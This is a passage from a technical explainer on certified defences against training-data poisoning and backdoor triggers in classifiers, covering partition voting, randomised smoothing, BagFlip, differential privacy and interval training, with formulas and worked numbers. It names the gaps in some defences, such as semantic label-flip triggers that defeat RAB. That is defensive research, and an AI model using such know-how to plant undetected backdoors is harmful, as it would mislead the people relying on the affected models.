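| 3 | 67.2% | 33.9% | 2.2% | 68.4% |

DPA used 3,000 base models and answered only when its radius was at least 1,200, enough for 600 altered examples. That requires a margin of 2,400 votes, and because EMBER has only two labels, at least 2,700 base models must agree. In each of DPA's wrong answers, at least 2,700 base models called a malicious file harmless. The attacker's changes could have reached at most 1,200 of them. The other 1,500 or more had trained on clean data and were still wrong, so the poison can't have caused their mistakes.

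The trigger also works as an evasion attack, and splitting the data into small parts probably made this easier. Each base model trained on only about 200 examples, compared with 600,000 for a single network. With a one-feature trigger, DPA gave more wrong answers than the undefended network.

PECAN avoids most of these mistakes by not counting votes that a trigger could change. It also needs 2,700 base models to agree on the label, with each vote certified against the trigger. This is hard to achieve with models trained on 200 examples each, which is why PECAN abstains so often.

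### Other ways to divide and count

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller parts and trains each base model on a fixed combination of them. A poisoned example therefore affects several base models, but there are also more of them in total. This helps because the attacker has less choice about which models to affect. In DPA, an attacker can aim each poisoned example at a base model that votes for the winner. In Finite Aggregation, one example may affect two base models, one of which already votes for the runner-up, so the attacker gains only one new vote.

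*Run-off election*, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps DPA's parts but changes how the votes are counted. The base models vote once to find the two leading labels and again to choose between them, so a model that first voted for a third label can still add to the winner's votes. Zhang and colleagues suggest using Finite Aggregation and run-off election to improve PECAN, since both give higher certified accuracy than DPA.

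*Bagging* trains each base model on a random sample of the training data, so the samples can overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong based a certificate on it at about the same time as DPA. If an attacker alters a few examples, most random samples won't contain them. Levine and Feizi compared random sampling with partitioning for a dataset of 60,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, with each base model trained on 50. A random sample has a 15.4% chance of containing poison, whereas up to 16.7% of the parts in a partition can contain it. Random sampling is therefore slightly better in theory, but the developer can train only a limited number of base models and must allow for error in estimating the vote. The resulting certificates are probabilistic, and Levine and Feizi report that their median radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were smaller than DPA's.

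*Feature partitioning*, by Hammoudeh and Lowd, divides the features among the base models and trains each model on every example. A trigger that occupies three fixed features can therefore affect at most three base models, however many training examples the attacker poisons with it. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on EMBER with a three-feature trigger, it beat PECAN, giving 0.7% wrong answers and 34.3% correct ones, compared with PECAN's 2.2% and 29.5%.

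But the method depends on the trigger staying in the same place. When Zhang and colleagues used three different triggers, which together occupied up to nine features, its share of correct answers fell to 13.1%, while PECAN's was 36.7%. On the image datasets, each base model used only 4 or 14 pixels, and the method abstained on every image. Its guarantee also can't cover false labels, because all the base models use the same labels.

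### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

All these methods certify robustness to only small amounts of poison on tasks harder than recognising handwritten digits. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that this limit comes mostly from the task, not the methods. They conjectured that if the best possible learning algorithm needs *n* clean examples to classify an input reliably, no defence with a training set of *N* examples can withstand more than about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. This bound is up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on *N* or *n*.

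If a learner needs *n* = 1,000 images to recognise a cat and the training set has *N* = 50,000, then *N*/*n* is 50. According to the conjecture, an attacker who can poison a few times 50 images should be able to defeat any defence. The intuition is that a random sample of 1,000 images would usually contain some poison, so the learner can't get the clean examples it needs. The conjecture assumes the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and delete examples.

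Wang and colleagues support it with an argument about two possible worlds. Suppose the correct label for an input is "cat" in one and "dog" in the other. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Two facts then follow:

- To tell the two worlds apart with an advantage of τ over guessing, a learner needs at least τ/δ clean examples.
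- By altering an average share δ of the training set, an attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other.

If δ is 1%, a learner needs at least 50 clean examples to reach an advantage of one half, and an attacker needs to alter about 500 examples in a training set of 50,000. If the two worlds become more alike and δ halves, the learner's minimum doubles and the number of examples the attacker needs to alter halves.

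Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks. In the first, there are *m* possible inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only classify inputs it has already seen. It needs about *m* examples to have a good chance of having seen a given input. Each input appears about *N*/*m* times in the training set, and poisoning about that many examples can defeat any learner. In the second task, each class has exactly one input, and in the third, the classes form round clouds of points. The proofs don't cover learners with a built-in preference for certain labels. Nobody has proved the conjecture for neural networks on real images.

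### How much better a vote could get

If the conjecture is true, DPA is already close to the best possible method. A developer can make each part just large enough for a good base model, with *n* examples, which gives *N*/*n* parts. If the winning label leads by a share Δ of the votes, the radius is about

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{n}.$$

This differs from the conjectured limit only by a constant factor, as does Finite Aggregation. A constant factor can still matter a great deal in practice, because a defence could withstand five times as much poison as DPA without contradicting the conjecture.

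The more promising approach is to reduce *n* by finding base models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues trained DPA's base models with stronger data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. On CIFAR-10 the base models reached the same accuracy with half as much data, so the developer could split the training set into twice as many parts. DPA then withstood about twice as much poison at a similar certified accuracy. On German traffic signs it withstood more than three times as much.

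Wang and colleagues also tested the conjecture on an apparent counterexample. A certified defence based on nearest neighbours, which labels an image using similar training images, had withstood much more poison than DPA when the user accepted low accuracy. If DPA is close to optimal, that defence must contain a learner that needs less data. They used its method of comparing images in DPA's base models and got similar robustness. This is what the conjecture predicts, but one example can't rule out a better defence of another kind.

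Levine and Feizi's results for false labels fit the same pattern. When the base models could learn features from trusted images, training each model on 50 labels gave 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 23.2% without those features. A developer with plenty of trusted data could in principle gain as much against other attacks.

The conjecture is about inputs without a trigger. Its limit also applies to joint certificates, since an attacker may choose not to use a trigger, but it doesn't show how much more a joint certificate must give up. In PECAN, that extra loss comes from the base models that abstain, so a better evasion certificate would increase the radius without changing the partition.

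The limit may also be too pessimistic about attacks on many inputs at once. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates attackers who want to raise a model's overall error. The conjecture assumes the attacker can choose different poison for each test input, but a real attacker has to use one poisoned dataset for all of them. Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy relies on the same assumption. A backdoor attacker also needs one set of poisoned examples to work on many triggered inputs, so a certificate for a whole group of inputs could be stronger than the separate certificates for each input suggest.

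These methods still certify against fewer poisoned images than known attacks use. Turner and colleagues planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 with 75 poisoned images. To certify against 75 altered images, a vote needs a radius of 150 and therefore at least 300 parts, which average no more than 167 images each. Levine and Feizi's base models were right only 35.2% of the time with 200 images. Halving the data they need, as Wang and colleagues did, would still leave them far from the near-unanimous agreement that such a radius requires.

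## Adding noise to the training data

The proof behind a partition vote assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a base model, even if the attacker only slightly brightened one pixel. When the trigger is faint, this assumption keeps the guarantee valid but makes it weaker than it could be. If the developer adds random noise to every training image, a faint trigger becomes hard to tell apart from the noise, and the developer can prove that it has little effect. This proof uses randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed against evasion attacks.

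### Randomised smoothing on a single image

To smooth a classifier *f*, the developer makes many copies of a test image *x*, adds separate random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs *f* on each one. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. The noise is usually Gaussian (a bell curve), with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let $p_A$ be the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy the winning label and $p_B$ the probability that it gives the runner-up.

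Suppose an attacker changes *x* to *x* + δ. The noisy copies of the two images form two overlapping clouds of points, with centres $\|\delta\|_2$ apart. If that distance is small compared with σ, most noisy images could have come from either cloud. The classifier receives only the noisy image, so its answers can't differ much between the two clouds.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests from 1933, shows how large the difference can be. The worst classifier separates its labels with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For any classifier, the winner's probability after the attack is at least

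$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the runner-up's is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ is the normal quantile.

If $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the quantiles are 1.28 and −1.28. After a change of size σ, the winner still has at least Φ(0.28), or 61%, and the runner-up has at most 39%. The two bounds meet at 50% when the change reaches 1.28σ. In general, the winner stays ahead as long as

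$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}.$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in 2019. It doesn't depend on how *f* works internally, so it works for networks too large for other proof methods. More noise increases the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but it also makes images harder to classify, which lowers $p_A$.

### From one image to a whole training set

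*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to training data. A training set of *n* images with *d* pixels each is a list of *nd* numbers, about 47 million for MNIST. The smoothing proof works for any function of those numbers, including one that trains a neural network and returns its prediction.

RAB has five steps:

1. The developer adds separate Gaussian noise to every pixel of every training image and leaves the labels alone.
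2. The developer trains a base model on the noisy images.
3. The developer repeats this with fresh noise until there are *N* base models.
4. The base models vote on a test input, and the developer uses the votes to calculate a cautious lower bound on $p_A$ and upper bound on $p_B$.
5. The developer calculates the certified radius. If it is smaller than the trigger that the developer wants to cover, the system abstains.

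If the attacker changes the *i*-th image by $\delta_i$, the long list moves by the square root of the sum of all the $\|\delta_i\|_2^2$. That total must stay below the limit. When the attacker adds the same trigger δ to *r* images, the total is $\sqrt{r}\,\|\delta\|_2$, so the condition becomes

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}.$$

The table gives the limit for σ = 1, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In the last column, the change is spread evenly over a 3 × 3 patch.

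| Poisoned images | Largest trigger covered (ℓ<sub>2</sub>) | Largest change to each of nine pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| 500 | 0.057 | 0.019 |

A white 3 × 3 patch on a black background has a norm of 3, so the certificate doesn't cover it even in a single image. With 500 poisoned images, the certificate covers the patch only if it brightens each pixel by at most about five steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. To cover the white patch in 100 images at the same vote shares, the developer would need noise with a standard deviation of 23. Pixels in these images range from 0 to 1, so a network could learn almost nothing from them after that much noise was added.

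Different noise doesn't solve this. Weber and colleagues also derived a bound for uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value in an interval of width *w*. If the attacker changes one pixel by *t* in each of *r* images, the certificate holds as long as

$$\left(1-\frac{t}{w}\right)^r>1-\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}.$$

Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a width of 3.46. At the same vote shares as before, it covers a change of 1.39 in one image, slightly more than Gaussian noise does. It covers a change of 0.018 in each of 100 images, compared with 0.128 for Gaussian noise. The uniform limit shrinks roughly as 1/*r*, while the Gaussian limit shrinks as 1/√*r*.

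Weber and colleagues also proved that their general condition is tight. If an attack exceeds the limit, it would change the prediction of some learning algorithm with the same vote shares. A developer who knows only the vote shares therefore can't prove a larger radius with the same noise.

Base models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones. RAB therefore adds a fixed noise pattern, different for each base model, to the test input. A hash of the model's file determines the pattern, so the pattern is part of how that model makes predictions, and the proof still applies. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from around 20% to around 80% at small radii.

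### Which two models RAB compares

Let $x'$ be the triggered input and $\tilde y_i$ the label of the *i*-th training image after the attacker has tampered with it. If *g* is the smoothed classifier, RAB certifies that

$$g\big(x',\{(x_i+\delta_i,\tilde y_i)\}\big)=g\big(x',\{(x_i,\tilde y_i)\}\big).$$

The attacker's labels appear on both sides. Suppose an attacker adds a bright pixel to 100 images of a 7 and labels them 8. The right-hand side removes the pixels but keeps the labels, so the reference model also learns from 100 sevens labelled 8. If the certificate holds, the pixel adds nothing to what the false labels could achieve alone, which may be very little when the mislabelled sevens look like any others.

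An attacker can achieve much more with false labels by using them to plant a semantic trigger. If the attacker relabels every green car in the training set as a bird, every $\delta_i$ is zero and the two sides of the equation are identical. RAB can then certify the prediction at any radius, even though the model may classify a green car as a bird. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that false labels can defeat their defence and leave a combined method to future work.

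Both predictions use the triggered input, so the certificate covers only changes to the training data. It therefore still holds when the trigger is stronger at test time than in the training images, but the certified answer can be wrong if the trigger would also fool the reference model.

The general theorem in Weber and colleagues' paper allows a joint certificate, which also covers changes to the test input, provided that the developer adds random noise to that input independently of the training noise. The triggered test image then counts as one more altered image, so for a trigger of the same size in training and at test time, $\sqrt{r}$ in the formula becomes $\sqrt{r+1}$. With 100 poisoned images and the same vote shares, the limit falls only from 0.1282 to 0.1275. RAB doesn't meet the independence condition because its fixed patterns depend on the trained models. Rose and Oprea use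 a joint version of the bound when they compare RAB with their own method.

### How much RAB certified

Weber and colleagues tested three triggers: one pixel, four pixels and a noise pattern blended over the whole image. Each had an ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the one-pixel trigger changes its pixel by a tenth of the range, and the four-pixel trigger changes each of its pixels by a twentieth.

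They counted only triggered inputs that had fooled an ordinary model, so the ordinary model scores 0% by definition. The ranges in the table cover the three triggers. "Correct" means RAB gave the true label, with or without a certificate.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered inputs correct, RAB | Triggered inputs correct and certified, RAB | Triggered inputs correct after activation clustering |
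|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7–92.9% | 92.6% | 39.6–41.2% | 23.1–24.1% | 56.9–64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4–60.5% | 56.7–56.8% | 42.8–42.9% | 24.1–24.5% | 27.4–31.4% |
| ImageNette | 93.0–94.8% | 91.5–91.8% | 29.9–38.6% | 9.2–15.9% | 44.7–54.2% |

RAB hardly reduced clean accuracy, but it gave the wrong answer for more than half of these triggered inputs. Activation clustering did better on two of the three datasets. That comparison used attacks that weren't designed to evade the clustering, whereas RAB's certified figures hold for any pattern within the same limits.

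The tests were also easier than certifying models trained from scratch on the full datasets. Weber and colleagues started from pretrained networks and fine-tuned them on 0.1% of the training data (60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10). The noise protects only those images, so the certificate assumes that the pretrained weights are clean. A small training set also limits the attacker's total change. Even if all 60 MNIST images carried a trigger of norm 0.1, the total change would have a norm of only 0.77. At the noise level used for MNIST, σ = 0.5, RAB could certify this if about 94% of the base models agreed.

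The number of base models also limits the total change. Even if all 1,000 models agree, with a permitted error of 0.001 the developer can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which has a quantile of 2.46. The total change therefore can't exceed 2.46σ. At the noise level used for CIFAR-10, σ = 0.2, a trigger of norm 0.1 can appear in at most 24 images. Doubling the limit would require more than 16 million models. This is why certified accuracy in Weber and colleagues' tests falls suddenly to zero at a certain radius.

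A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, avoids the ceiling. Weber and colleagues calculated its vote probabilities under Gaussian noise exactly, after rounding the distances to 200 levels, so the developer doesn't need to sample noise. The calculation took 2.5 seconds per input. On a dataset of 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers, they certified between 33.3% and 41.7% of the triggered inputs that had fooled the ordinary classifier. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they certified less than 2%, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise images.

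### A different noise level for each example

RAB uses the same σ for every image. *Cert-SSBD* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this suits few images, because some are much closer to the model's decision boundary than others.

Suppose an image far from the boundary gets 99% of the votes at σ = 0.25 and 97% at σ = 0.5. With only two classes, its radius grows from 0.58 to 0.94, so more noise is better. An image near the boundary might get 80% of the votes at σ = 0.25, for a radius of 0.21, but lose the vote at σ = 0.5.

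Cert-SSBD searches for a good noise level for each example. The certified radius has no formula that the developer can optimise directly, so the method estimates a related quantity from random samples and adjusts the noise level in small steps to increase it. It then adds noise at the chosen levels to several copies of the training set, trains a model on each copy and combines the models' predictions.

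RAB's proof compares two datasets under the same noise, so it fails when the noise level depends on the image, because an attacker who changes an image may also change its noise level. To address this, Qiao and colleagues store a certified region for each example and adjust the regions so that they don't overlap and the prediction is constant within each one. The size of one example's region can therefore depend on which other examples the system has stored.

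Their stated aim is that a test input should get the same label whether the model learned from clean or poisoned data, as long as the trigger is small. This matches a training-only certificate like RAB's, not a joint one. They report better certification than earlier methods on several benchmarks. But choosing σ more carefully doesn't change the main difficulty, which is that the total change grows with every poisoned image.

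### BagFlip combines sampling with noise

In RAB, every base model trains on all the poisoned images. Bagging instead trains each model on a random sample that contains little poison, but its proof guarantees nothing about a model whose sample contains any.

If an attacker poisons 600 of the 60,000 MNIST images, or 1%, and each base model trains on 100 random draws, 63% of the samples contain at least one poisoned image. The certificate for plain bagging requires the winning label to lead the runner-up by more than twice that share, or 127 percentage points, which is impossible. Even if all the base models agree, the certificate can't cover more than 0.69% poison with samples of 100.

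BagFlip, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2022, adds noise to random samples of the training set so that the poison in them does less damage. It works on data where each feature has a fixed number of possible values, *K*. The developer draws a sample, then replaces each feature and each label with probability γ, using a value picked at random from the *K* possibilities. The developer adds the same kind of noise to the features of the test input.

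With black-and-white pixels and γ = 0.2, a pixel keeps its value 90% of the time and flips 10% of the time, so a white pixel in a noisy image could have been black in the original. If an attacker alters one pixel, the probability of any given noisy image changes by at most a factor of nine. Each additional altered pixel multiplies that limit by nine.

If a sample contains *c* poisoned examples, with up to *s* altered values in each, and the trigger alters *t* features of the test input, the attack changes at most

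$$cs+t$$

values in all. The developer knows the probability of each *c*, because it depends only on the sample size and the share of poisoned examples. The proof calculates the worst effect for each *c* and averages the results. It covers the poison and the trigger together, so BagFlip gives a joint certificate.

BagFlip counts how many features change, not how much they change. This suits small patches, but a blended trigger that slightly changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image counts as 784 changes. Rose and Oprea point out that BagFlip also treats the label as one more feature, so labels must have the same number of possible values as the features. For example, it can't certify against false labels among ten digits if the pixels are only black or white.

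### One calculation for many kinds of noise

BagFlip's proof works only for its own type of noise, so a developer who wanted Gaussian noise on the images and random flips on the labels would need a new proof. Rose and Oprea replaced these separate proofs with one general calculation. The developer chooses how to sample the training set and which noise to add to the images, the labels and the test input, and the calculation combines a bound for each part.

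It uses *f*-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Let *P* be the distribution of the noisy data without an attack and *Q* the distribution with one. For a convex function *f* with *f*(1) = 0, the *f*-divergence is the average of $f(Q/P)$ over outcomes drawn from *P*. The most useful for certificates is the hockey-stick divergence. For a number β of 1 or more, it is

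$$H_\beta(Q\|P)=\max_S\big[Q(S)-\beta P(S)\big],$$

where *S* can be any set of outcomes.

Let *S* contain the outcomes in which a base model gives a losing label. Its probability without an attack is $1-p_A$, so its probability after the attack is at most

$$\beta(1-p_A)+H_\beta(Q\|P).$$

In a two-class task, the prediction is safe if this is below one half for any choice of β.

The developer now needs an upper bound on $H_\beta$. Suppose *s* of the *k* draws in a sample are poisoned, the attacker can change each poisoned image by up to $\varepsilon_f$, and the trigger can change the test input by up to $\varepsilon_{te}$. With Gaussian noise, the clouds with and without the attack are at most

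$$d_s=\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2+\varepsilon_{te}^2}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations apart. The hockey-stick divergence between two Gaussian clouds at distance *d* is

$$h_\beta(d)=\Phi\!\left(\frac d2-\frac{\ln\beta}{d}\right)-\beta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac d2-\frac{\ln\beta}{d}\right).$$

Averaging $h_\beta(d_s)$ over the possible values of *s*, weighted by their probabilities, gives the bound.

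In a task with two digits, suppose each base model learns from 100 draws, 2% of the training images are poisoned, and σ, $\varepsilon_f$ and $\varepsilon_{te}$ are all 1. Suppose also that 96% of the base models vote for the winner. With β = 1, the divergence is at most 0.59, so the losing label could get up to 0.04 + 0.59 = 63% of the votes, which is more than half, and the proof fails. With β = 4, the divergence is at most 0.317, so the losing label could get at most 4 × 0.04 + 0.317 = 48%, and the prediction is certified. A larger β helps when the vote is nearly unanimous, because four times a very small probability is still small.

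With BagFlip's noise, this calculation gives the same certificates as BagFlip but takes less computation when the attacker can alter only a few features. It can also use different noise for features and labels, which removes the restriction on false labels.

### What the combined method certified

The two-digit example uses settings from Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST-17, which contains only the digits 1 and 7. They used 10,000 base models and considered an attacker who keeps the labels correct, changes images by up to 1 in ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance and uses a trigger of the same size. With 2% of the training set poisoned, or about 260 of 13,007 images, they achieved over 45% certified accuracy. RAB certified nothing when more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned.

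RAB's formula explains the gap. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attacker changes 65 training images and the test image by 1 each, for a total L2 change of about 8.1. With σ = 1, even if all 10,000 models agree, RAB can certify against a total change of only about 3.2, which corresponds to nine poisoned training images plus the test image. In the combined method, the average sample contains just two poisoned draws at a poisoning rate of 2%.

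But 45% is low for a task with two classes, because a classifier that always gives the more common digit is right at least half the time, and no attack can change its answer. At this level of poisoning, the method is much better than RAB but does not yet produce a useful classifier.

Noise also quickly stops helping as the attacker's changes get larger. In Rose and Oprea's MNIST tests without a trigger, most of the noise's advantage was gone once each image could change by 2. The noise in those tests had σ = 0.5, so a change of 2 is four standard deviations, and a training algorithm could distinguish the clean image from the altered one about 98% of the time. A sample containing such an image is almost as bad as one in which the attacker created the image from scratch. More noise would hide the change, but it would also hide the digit. For large changes, Rose and Oprea recommend bagging without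 noise.

Plain bagging also had higher certified accuracy when there was no poison, since noise makes the base models worse. Gaussian noise was usually the best type. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes and there was no more than about 1.2% poison. Laplace noise, which takes extreme values more often than Gaussian noise, was slightly better under that limit from 1.5% poison upwards.

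Noise on the labels was harder to use. A network can still recognise an image when each of its hundreds of pixels is a little wrong, but the image has only one label, and a wrong label teaches the network the wrong answer. Rose and Oprea kept each true label with probability 0.9 and otherwise changed it at random, which improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks. On MNIST-17, strong noise on both images and labels let them certify some predictions with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned.

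These experiments allowed either false labels or a trigger, but not both. The calculation can handle the combination, which an attack like BadNets requires, but Rose and Oprea didn't measure how much accuracy would remain. They also say that they don't fully understand how to balance smaller samples against stronger noise. Because the certificates make no assumptions about the training algorithm, they must hold even for one that reacts as badly as possible to every change in its data. Rose and Oprea suggest that using what is known about how the base models learn could make the certificates stronger.

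## Bounding the effect of poison through the training process

Voting and smoothing treat the learning algorithm as unknown, but most networks learn through many small adjustments to their weights. If a developer can limit how far poisoned examples shift each adjustment, those limits combine into a bound on how far the examples can shift the finished model.

### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A randomised algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible outputs,

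$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Here the output is a trained model. If ε and δ are small, someone who sees the model can learn very little about whether a particular example was in the training data. The same inequality limits a poisoner, because one example can barely change how likely training is to produce any given kind of model.

If δ is zero and an attacker changes *R* examples, applying the inequality *R* times shows that the changes multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{R\varepsilon}$. In a two-class task where 95% of trained models give the winning label, the other label starts at 5%, so it can't reach 50% as long as $e^{R\varepsilon}$ is below 10. The guarantee therefore covers up to 23 changed examples if ε is 0.1, two if ε is 1, and none if ε is 3.

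The percentages refer to repeated training runs with fresh randomness, so the developer has to train many models and take a vote over their predictions. Differential privacy alone certifies only against changes to the training data, because the argument holds the test input fixed.

### Clipping and noise in DP-SGD

The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent calculates a gradient for each example in a small batch, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example, and then moves the weights by the average. DP-SGD changes each step as follows:

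1. The developer includes each training example in the batch with a small probability γ.
2. The developer calculates each example's gradient and shrinks any gradient longer than *C* to length *C*. This is called clipping.
3. The developer adds the gradients together, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C*.
4. The developer updates the weights with the noisy sum.

Clipping ensures that one poisoned example can shift the sum by at most *C*, whatever the example contains. The noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect, and random batching leaves any given example out of most steps.

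DP-SGD limits gradients and adds noise much as gradient shaping does, and its certificates don't cover attacks that alter the training code either.

### Combining training noise and test-time noise

The developer can add Gaussian noise to the test input to cover a trigger as well, but it is difficult to combine two kinds of randomness in one proof. Saxena, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann use privacy profiles to do this in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*.

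A single pair (ε, δ) describes a random process only roughly. The privacy profile δ(ε) gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. It is the same hockey-stick divergence that Rose and Oprea use, with β equal to $e^\varepsilon$. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy shows that if a label has probability *p* without an attack, its probability after the attack is at least

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)$$

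for every ε. In a two-class task, the prediction is safe if this exceeds one half for any choice of ε.

Profiles are useful because a computer can combine them. Let *P* be the distribution of outcomes without the attack and *Q* the distribution with it. The privacy loss of an outcome *y* is

$$L(y)=\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

When two stages use independent randomness, their probabilities multiply, so their privacy losses add. The developer can therefore compute the distribution of the loss at each training step, combine the steps, add the loss from the test-time noise and convert the total into one profile, which gives a joint certificate. The stages can use different kinds of noise.

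With DP-SGD, a rough calculation shows how the parts interact. Saxena and colleagues found that at their settings each step behaves much like plain Gaussian noise. On that approximation, *R* added or deleted examples separate the two distributions by about

$$\frac{R\sqrt{E\gamma}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations after *E* passes through the data. Their settings for CIFAR-10 were σ = 3 and γ = 128/50,000. After ten passes, each poisoned example therefore adds about 0.053. If 95% of the models agree, the certificate can withstand a separation of 1.64, or 30 added images. If it must also cover a trigger as large as the standard deviation of the test-time noise, the limit falls to 24.

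Thirty images is 0.06% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Covering 75 added images, the number Turner and colleagues poisoned, would require about 99.997% of the models to agree. The developer would need to train more than 200,000 models to establish that level of agreement with a 0.1% chance of error, even if they all gave the same answer.

### Partitions with test-time noise

Saxena and colleagues also combine test-time noise with DPA's partition vote. They treat DPA as a random process that picks one of the *N* parts and uses the model trained on it. If *R* parts contain poison and the test-time noise has profile $\delta_b$, the combined profile is

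$$\delta_c(\varepsilon)=\frac{R}{N}+\left(1-\frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

The first term is the chance of picking a poisoned part, where the proof assumes the attacker has full control. The second is the chance of picking a clean part, where only the trigger matters.

Take a two-class task with *N* = 100 and *R* = 10. Suppose that a randomly chosen base model, given a noisy copy of the clean test image, returns the winning label with probability 0.95. The calculation has three steps:

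1. The attacker controls 10 of the 100 models. At worst, this removes 0.10 of the winner's 0.95 and leaves 0.85.
2. The other 90 models therefore give the winning label at least 0.85/0.90 = 94.4% of the time before the attacker adds a trigger.
3. A trigger of ℓ<sub>2</sub> size *t* reduces that share to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.944)-t/\sigma)$, where σ is now the standard deviation of the test-time noise. If *t* = σ, this is 72.3%, so the winner's overall probability is at least 0.9 × 0.723 = 65%.

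The prediction is certified for a trigger of size σ. The winner's guaranteed share reaches 50% at 1.45σ. Repeating the calculation for other values of *R* shows how poison reduces the room for a trigger:

| Poisoned parts out of 100 | Largest trigger covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64σ |
| 10 | 1.45σ |
| 20 | 1.22σ |
| 30 | 0.90σ |
| 40 | 0.42σ |

Saxena and colleagues state the theorem for *R* changes to the dataset, including replaced examples, but the proof depends on the number of changed parts. With DPA's usual hash, replacing an image can change two parts, so the guarantee against ten changed parts in this example covers ten added images but only five replaced ones.

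Unlike PECAN's joint certificate, which is deterministic, this certificate is probabilistic because it relies on test-time noise. But the noise works with any base model, including networks too large for PECAN's checks.

### Results and limits of the privacy approach

Saxena and colleagues certified predictions against joint attacks, training with DP-SGD for eight passes over MNIST and ten over CIFAR-10. They compared DP-SGD with DPA using 100 parts on both datasets and also 130 on MNIST. They report higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD than earlier analyses gave. In another MNIST experiment, they also added noise to the training images to cover an attacker who can alter those images only slightly.

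All the models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The certificates therefore assume that nobody poisoned the pretrained weights, just as RAB's do.

Saxena and colleagues also found a mistake in a certificate for DP-SGD that Liu, Cullen and colleagues published in 2023. Clipping limits each example's effect on the gradient sum to *C*, so *R* examples can shift it by up to *RC*. The 2023 proof used *C* for the whole group, which made its guarantees too strong. Saxena and colleagues derived a corrected version for their comparison. Testing a certificate against known attacks may not expose an error like this in its proof.

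They acknowledge three limits. The developer has to train many models, although this can happen in advance and in parallel. The analysis treats additions and deletions separately, so certifying *R* changes means checking *R* + 1 combinations. Clipping and noise can also make the models less accurate.

### Tracking every weight the attacker could produce

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) trains only one model and adds no noise. It replaces each weight with an interval that contains every value the attacker could make it take. If no weights within the final intervals can change a prediction, no allowed poisoning can change it either. An earlier paper, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), introduced this principle.

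The intervals start with zero width, because the attacker can't alter the starting weights. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The developer calculates the lowest and highest values that every unit in the network could output, given the current weight intervals. If the attacker can slightly alter the training images, the pixels have intervals too.
2. Working backwards through the network, the developer calculates an interval for each example's gradient.
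3. The developer combines these into an interval [Δ<sub>L</sub>, Δ<sub>U</sub>] for the average gradient, allowing for up to *n* poisoned examples in the batch.
4. With step size α, the developer updates each weight's interval from [θ<sub>L</sub>, θ<sub>U</sub>] to

$$[\theta_L-\alpha\Delta_U,\ \theta_U-\alpha\Delta_L].$$

If the attacker can replace an example with anything, its gradient could be arbitrarily large. AGT therefore also needs clipping, but it limits each entry to between −κ and κ instead of limiting the gradient's length. In a batch of *b* examples, *n* replacements can then contribute at most *n*κ/*b* to any entry of the average gradient.

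After training, the developer runs a test input through the network using the final weight intervals. The prediction is safe if the lowest possible score for its label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label. If the test input is fixed, the certificate is training-only. To cover a trigger, the developer also gives each input pixel an interval, which makes the certificate joint for triggers that stay within those intervals.

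The certificate is deterministic, but it applies to a single training run with a fixed starting point, order of examples and settings. The attacker may know all of these in advance but can't change them.

### Why the intervals widen

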